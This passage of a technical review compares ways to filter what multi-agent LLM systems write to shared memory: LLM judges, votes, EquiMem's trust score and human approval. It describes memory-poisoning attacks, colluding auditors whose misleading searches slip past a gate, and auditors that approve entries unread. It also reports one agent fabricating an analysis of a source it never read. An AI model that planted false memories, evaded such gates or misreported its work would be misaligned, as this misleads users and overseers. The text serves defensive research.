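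A panel can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Pombal and colleagues got better results by combining the largest model from each of five families. The majority verdict was at least as accurate as each model's own and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The quality of the judges contributed more to this improvement than the variety of families. A developer who can run only one strong scorer would therefore probably do better with the most accurate one available than with a panel of weaker ones. Dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced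 self-preference.

A judge that has a reference answer doesn't have to rely only on its own beliefs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that reference answers significantly changed self-preference in most cases, but the judges favoured their own outputs with or without one. Gates rarely have a reference answer, because a developer who had one could compare it with the candidate directly. The nearest substitute is a source text. ConsistencyGate's scorers had one, and all four still admitted some false facts.

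Developers can use human labels to correct a scorer that gives all writers, or one writer, scores that are too high. If a scorer adds 13 points to every answer from its own model, the developer can raise the threshold for that writer by 13. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the errors separately for each pair of scorer and writer. But if the scorer gives a false answer the same score of 95 as a true one, no threshold can separate them, and the developer needs a scorer with more knowledge or the ability to look up the evidence.

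Labels can also teach a scorer what to look for, with mixed results. In the TASTE experiments, showing models examples of experts' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training worked better in an actual gate. Xiong and colleagues' filter improved on all three tasks after learning from 300 outputs labelled using an answer key.

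Experts' labels take a long time to collect and can be unreliable. In the TASTE study, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when they had discussed their disagreements and reported strong confidence. At ten minutes per proposal, one expert would need 50 hours to produce 300 labels, and many of those labels would be too uncertain to use.

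## Votes, structural checks and human approval in place of a single scorer

A developer can also replace the scorer with a vote among the agents, an algorithm that inspects the store, or a person's approval. One paper from May 2026 presents EquiMem, which replaces agents' votes with such an algorithm, and another from the same month proposes that a person approve what agents share.

### A confident error, a hesitant truth and no decision

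*EQUIMEM* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that debate a question over several rounds and save facts to a shared store. In each round, one agent proposes an entry and the others audit it. The simplest way for such a group to filter entries is a majority vote.

To illustrate how a vote can fail, the paper describes three agents discussing who directed *E.T.* (Steven Spielberg). In one version, the first agent says it is sure the director was Tobe Hooper. The second agrees enthusiastically, and the third has doubts but won't argue because the other two are confident. The error enters the store and reads like an established fact.

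In another version, an agent suggests Spielberg but adds "I think". One auditor insists on Hooper and another objects that the claim is too uncertain, so the group rejects a true entry. In the last version, all three are unsure, and they store either nothing or a guess that it may have been Hooper.

In all three cases, the outcome depends on how sure the agents sound. None of the three checks the claim against what the store already holds.

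### Why approving without checking can pay

Meng and colleagues also give a game-theoretic reason to distrust votes. Checking an entry costs an auditor effort, and its vote changes the outcome only if the other auditors are evenly split. If *p* is the chance of an even split and *c* is the cost of checking, then

gain from checking ≤ 2*p* − *c*

The 2 is there because the paper measures how well an entry fits the store on a scale from −1 to 1, so one vote can change the result by at most 2.

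With five auditors, one auditor's vote decides the result only when the other four split evenly. If each of the four approves 90% of entries, this happens 4.9% of the time, and checking can be worthwhile only if the effort is valued at less than about 0.1. An even split also becomes less likely as the group grows. An auditor that approves everything unread saves the effort and almost never changes the result.

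The paper's claim that this holds for any group of two or more auditors is too strong. If each of the other four auditors independently approves half of all entries, they split evenly 37.5% of the time, and a check that takes little effort could be worth making. The argument also explains only why an auditor would skip the check, not how it would then vote, since rejecting everything unread would save just as much effort.

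The proof describes what a self-interested auditor would do. It doesn't predict how language-model agents behave, because they aren't normally rewarded for saving effort. Still, a model that tends to agree with other auditors would produce the same approvals. Meng and colleagues add that a majority of auditors acting together can approve or block any entry.

### Votes and reviewers in two experiments

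The benchmark by Li and colleagues includes a slightly different majority vote, which counts the sources that agents cite and admits a claim if at least one supports it and no visible source contradicts it. A second vote requires two independent sources and counts near-identical texts as one. A third gate admits a claim only if a recent source labelled as authoritative supports it.

The table gives *f*/*r* for each gate, calculated from the published rates. A gate with a value above 1 raises the share of false entries.

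| Gate | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.04 | 1.41 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Two independent sources | 2.41 | 2.10 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Authoritative source | 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.03 | 0.34 |

Neither vote improved the mix with any of the four models. The benchmark is a hard test for votes because its false claims usually come with a supporting source. The stricter vote did worst because it rejected nearly all true claims, many of which had only one source.

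The rule about authoritative sources worked well with three of the models, but it relies entirely on the label. The model that answered from the store never repeated a reworded false claim when Li and colleagues labelled it as web text, but repeated it 70% of the time when they labelled it as a document from an official register.

An auditor that reads the store can adopt the error it is supposed to catch. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes three agents that share a store containing a revoked policy. The agent carrying out the task took the unsafe action in 354 of 810 runs. A reviewing agent queried the store separately and never saw that agent's proposal, yet all three agents were unsafe about equally often. When a filter kept revoked entries out of their search results, none of the agents was ever unsafe.

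### How EquiMem scores a new entry

EquiMem calculates a trust score between 0 and 1 from the contents of the store and from searches the auditors were already making, without asking the auditors for their opinion. One version is for graphs of linked facts. The other, described here, is for stores that represent each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.

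The first part of the score measures how crowded the new entry's neighbourhood is. The program counts the stored entries within a certain distance and compares the count with the average:

density score = 1 − (neighbours of the new entry / average number of neighbours)

A falsehood planted in a crowded region would turn up in many searches, so the density score is low there.

The second part measures how much the entry would change what other agents find. For each auditor, the program picks one of that auditor's pending searches at random, runs it with and without the new entry, and compares the two lists of five results. The difference ranges from 0 if the lists are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common, and changes near the top count for more.

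search score = 1 − average of (auditor's weight × difference between the lists)

An auditor's weight falls when it submits empty or malformed searches and recovers when it submits valid ones. The program combines the two parts by taking the square root of their product:

trust score = √(density score × search score)

Multiplying the scores prevents a high score on one part from offsetting a very low score on the other. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5 but give a trust score of only 0.3. A rubric that adds up points, like the one in INMS, lacks this protection.

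In the paper's main example, the agents must work out whether the directors of *Jaws* and *E.T.* were born in the same city. One proposes an entry stating that Hooper directed *E.T.* and was born in Austin, so the cities differ. An auditor's search for the director of *E.T.* had returned a correct entry about Spielberg, and the new entry pushes it out of first place. The new entry's density score of 0.31 and search score of 0.18 give it a trust score of 0.24, below the threshold of 0.52, so the gate rejects it. A language model that read only the entry gave it 0.78 and would have admitted it.

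The example's score of 0.31 doesn't match the published formula, which gives −0.42 because the new entry has 1.42 times the average number of neighbours. The formula also gives a score of zero to any entry with an average number of neighbours, so the experiments presumably used a different version.

### A threshold that tends to rise

EquiMem's threshold starts at 0.5 and, once the gate has admitted at least 30 entries, becomes the median trust score of the most recently admitted ones. Until then, the gate provisionally accepts everything. A developer therefore doesn't have to choose the threshold, and it can adapt to stores in which scores generally run high or low.

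However, the median covers only admitted entries, and every new one scores at least as high as the current median. Suppose the gate keeps the last three scores, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the threshold is 0.5. A new entry scores 0.7 and replaces the oldest, 0.4, which leaves 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and raises the threshold to 0.6. The next entry scores 0.65, and the threshold rises to 0.65. It can hardly ever fall again, even if later candidates are just as good as the earlier ones.

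The thresholds in the paper's examples all lie between 0.48 and 0.55, so the threshold may rise slowly, or the debates may be too short for the rise to matter. In a store that runs for months, a rising threshold could gradually shut out good entries. Including the scores of rejected candidates in the median would fix this, but the gate would then reject about half of all candidates whatever their quality.

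### Lower weight instead of deletion

The program multiplies each stored entry's embedding by the square root of the entry's trust score, which moves low-scoring entries down in agents' search results.

Suppose an entry with a trust score of 0.64 matches a search at 0.75, and an entry with a trust score of 0.81 matches it at 0.70. Their multipliers are 0.8 and 0.9, so their adjusted matches are 0.60 and 0.63, and the more trusted entry comes first. This works only if the search uses the length of an embedding. Cosine similarity, a common measure, ignores length, so the multiplier would have no effect on it.

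Meng and colleagues give two reasons for lowering an entry's weight. An agent that crafts a falsehood to score just above the threshold gains little, because the entry still ranks low. The program can also raise a doubtful entry's weight if later evidence supports it, which it couldn't do if the entry had been deleted. They don't specify what would trigger the rescoring.

They also write that EquiMem deletes no entry, but this applies only to entries already admitted. A candidate below the threshold never enters the store, so if a true entry is rejected, later evidence can't help it.

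*HEDGE* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) postpones the decision on doubtful candidates. A small trained model decides whether to store, back up or omit each candidate, and the program reconsiders backed-up candidates after up to two rounds of debate. With this gate, agents got 57.8% of questions right on ConflictQA, a test with conflicting evidence, compared with 51.7% when the program stored every candidate. The store was also about 40% smaller. The model learned from whether agents later used an entry, so it selects for usefulness and could well keep a popular error.

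### Results against language-model auditors

Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem with six agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The tasks came from HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), LoCoMo, ALFWorld and WebShop. They compared EquiMem with three other gates. One has a language model score each entry, another rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the third, A-MemGuard, checks for consensus among lines of reasoning drawn from related memories.

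The table shows the results for one combination of store and debate system, MemoryBank with AutoGen. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Gate | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store at all | 27.5 | 20.2 | 62.1 | 21.4 |
| Store without a gate | 33.6 | 21.4 | 64.9 | 25.6 |
| Language-model auditor | 39.2 | 29.2 | 68.6 | 31.6 |
| Improbable-text filter | 43.7 | 30.6 | 70.9 | 37.6 |
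| A-MemGuard | 41.1 | 34.1 | 74.0 | 39.1 |
| EquiMem | 52.0 | 39.6 | 79.2 | 46.8 |

EquiMem came first in all 48 combinations of store, debate system and task in the main experiment. It added 0.9 seconds to each HotpotQA task, while the language-model auditor added 16.5. The paper states that EquiMem also came first with two other models, but its table shows two exceptions. The improbable-text filter did slightly better on LoCoMo and ALFWorld with a small DeepSeek model and a graph store.

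The language-model auditor was at a disadvantage because it was given only the proposed entry, while EquiMem could use the whole store. An auditor that could read the stored entry about Spielberg might have caught the claim about Hooper, which is the kind of check ConsistencyGate's scorer attempts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a calculation beats a language model given the same information. A-MemGuard may also be an easy baseline to beat. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, its consistency check rejected none of the false candidates with two of the four models, 1% with a third and 18% with Llama.

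The paper reports task scores but not false-admission rates or the number of entries each gate admitted. EquiMem's agents may have done better because their store was more accurate or just because it was smaller.

Meng and colleagues removed parts of the gate one at a time. Without the search score, the HotpotQA result in the table fell from 52.0 to 39.4, and without the density score it fell to 45.0. They didn't test the effect of giving doubtful entries less weight.

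An outside test found a much smaller benefit. Abaskohi and colleagues added EquiMem to G-Memory, a graph store, and the HotpotQA score with AutoGen rose from 36.1 to 37.7. In the original paper, the score for the same combination rose from 35.7 to 52.5. Across all the outside tests, EquiMem added between 0.5 and 1.7 points. Abaskohi and colleagues used different models and were presenting a competing system, so neither result is conclusive, but a developer shouldn't count on a gain of 17 points.

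EquiMem also lost less under attack: when three of the six agents planted false entries or submitted misleading searches, its performance fell by 9% to 16%, compared with 19% to 35% for the language-model auditor and the improbable-text filter. Meng and colleagues credit the auditors' weights, which fall when agents cheat, but that can't explain the result for misleading searches in the embedding version as published. There, a colluding auditor submits a search that the false entry doesn't affect, so the difference between its two lists is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a lower weight.

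### True entries that displace old ones

EquiMem treats a large change in search results as a warning sign. In another of the paper's examples, the store records that Alice moved to Boston, and an agent claims that she works in San Francisco because many technology companies are there. The claim displaces the Boston entry in the auditors' searches and gets a trust score of 0.40, and the gate rejects it. However, a true entry can also cause a large change in search results.

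The same check could also keep out a correction, as might happen with ConsistencyGate. If the store already held the San Francisco claim, the true entry about Boston would displace it in the same searches and get an equally low search score, so the gate would probably reject the correction.

A new fact can score badly even if it contradicts nothing. If an auditor is searching for the director of *E.T.* and the store has no answer, a correct answer goes to the top of the results and changes them. The search score therefore gives the lowest marks to the entries that best answer current questions. An entry on a subject nobody is searching for changes no results and gets full marks, whether it is true or false.

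Meng and colleagues describe three failures of their system, two of which result from this dependence on the store. When the store is nearly empty, it contains nothing that a new entry could contradict, so any entry gets a perfect 1.0. In a graph store, the gate gave 0.08 to the correct statement that an apple was "inside" the fridge, because the store had used only "located in". That rejection did no harm because the fact was already stored, but a new fact in unfamiliar wording could be rejected in the same way.

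The third failure occurs when most of the agents share a mistake. Four of five auditors assumed that Alice's new job was in New York and searched accordingly, so a false entry about New York matched their searches well, scored 0.70 and entered the store. Replacing votes with searches doesn't remove correlated errors, because the same models produce the searches.

*Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* provides the closest test of whether familiarity is a good sign of truth. Its gate also scores entries by how well they fit a graph, without using a language model. Every planted falsehood named something already in the graph, but only 53% of the true answers did, so the gate scored the falsehoods higher than true facts that mentioned something new. The original version of the gate rejected none of the 122 planted entries. This isn't a direct test of EquiMem, which calculates its scores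 differently.

Leaving the conflict in the store worked much better in the same paper. When two entries disagreed, the program showed the debating agents both, along with who wrote each one and how much support it had. Compared with showing only the top-ranked entry, this raised the answer score (F1) from 0.116 to 0.456 and cut successful attacks from 22 to 7, while using nearly the same resources. The agents had a question to answer and could weigh the two claims against other evidence. A gate can't do this because it has to decide in advance.

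Removing duplicates can also delete a conflicting entry before anything checks for conflicts. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that its service removed duplicates immediately but looked for contradictions later. "Alice works in Boston" and "Alice works in San Francisco" are similar enough that a program might discard the second as a duplicate.

### A person who decides what agents share

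*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) compares a gate to selective breeding. Agents produce many candidate memories, and whoever decides which survive shapes how later agents behave. Automatic tests are a good choice when developers can measure what they want. For qualities such as sound judgment or honesty about uncertainty, the paper proposes that a human operator, or a process with an explicit decision-maker, approve each entry.

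A memory would need evidence and formal approval only if it were to become a lasting lesson for all the agents. Each agent would keep private notes that suit its role, which would also stop specialised agents from becoming alike. Temporary project notes and old research files would stay in separate stores with lighter rules.

The record of each decision includes who drafted the entry, what evidence supported it, who approved it and which earlier version it replaced. A correction supersedes an old entry without overwriting it, and the old version stays available for inspection along with rejected candidates.

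Cuadros and colleagues illustrate the proposal with records from one running system. Before the system had an approval process, three false entries got into an automatic memory file and stayed there until an audit found them. Nobody counted how many entries the audit could have covered, so the error rate is unknown. The operators marked the file as unselected, meaning it had never passed a review.

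By late April 2026, the approved store held 12 records of events. The operator had ratified ten of them, and two were still proposals. The store also held eight general principles, all ratified. A separate registry tracked 22 versions of 17 resources. A reviewer found defects in one version of the registry itself and marked it as failed. A revised version passed, and the failed one remained on record.

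The approval process didn't stop an agent from making up an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The operators recorded the incident and ratified a new principle that agents should abstain when they don't know. The paper doesn't measure whether fabrication became rarer afterwards.

Cuadros and colleagues say these records don't show that human approval is better than an automatic gate. The records come from a single system with no comparison group. They document only one rejection, of a version of the registry, so they can't show how often the operator wrongly admits or rejects a memory. Cuadros and colleagues also warn that a human reviewer can be biased or a bottleneck and may not understand the subject, and that it is unclear what to do when reviewers disagree.

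### What rejected entries are good for

Keeping rejected entries lets reviewers estimate how many good ones the gate wrongly rejected, which can't be measured in most stores. Suppose a gate admits 800 entries, of which 760 turn out to be good, and rejects 200. A reviewer checks a random sample of 50 rejected entries and finds 10 good ones. This suggests that the gate rejected about 40 good entries in all, so its recall is about 95%.

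A developer can use the same sample to reset a threshold or train a scorer. But the rejected entries have to stay out of agents' searches, or the gate has no effect.

### The reviewer's time

Cuadros and colleagues don't report how long the reviews took. Reviewing twelve records would be little work, but agents can easily produce thousands. At ten minutes each, as in the TASTE study, 1,000 candidates would take 167 hours. A tired reviewer who approves everything filters no better than an auditor that votes without checking.

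Software can make each decision quicker. *memorywire* (2026) describes a format that shows a reviewer how a proposed entry differs from the present contents of the store, much as programmers review changes to code. The program saves the entry only if the reviewer approves. It can ask for approval when an agent tries to add, merge or delete memories, but not when the agent reads them. A reviewer who saw "Boston" about to become "San Francisco" would at least know there was a conflict to look into, whereas EquiMem would count the conflict against the newer claim.

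A developer could also let a scorer decide the easy cases and send only entries with borderline scores to a person. This saves time but misses the entries that the scorer confidently misjudges. Having the person also review a random sample of high-scoring entries would show how common such errors are. It would also be useful for the person to review entries that would replace an existing one, since neither a vote nor agreement with the store can establish which version is true.
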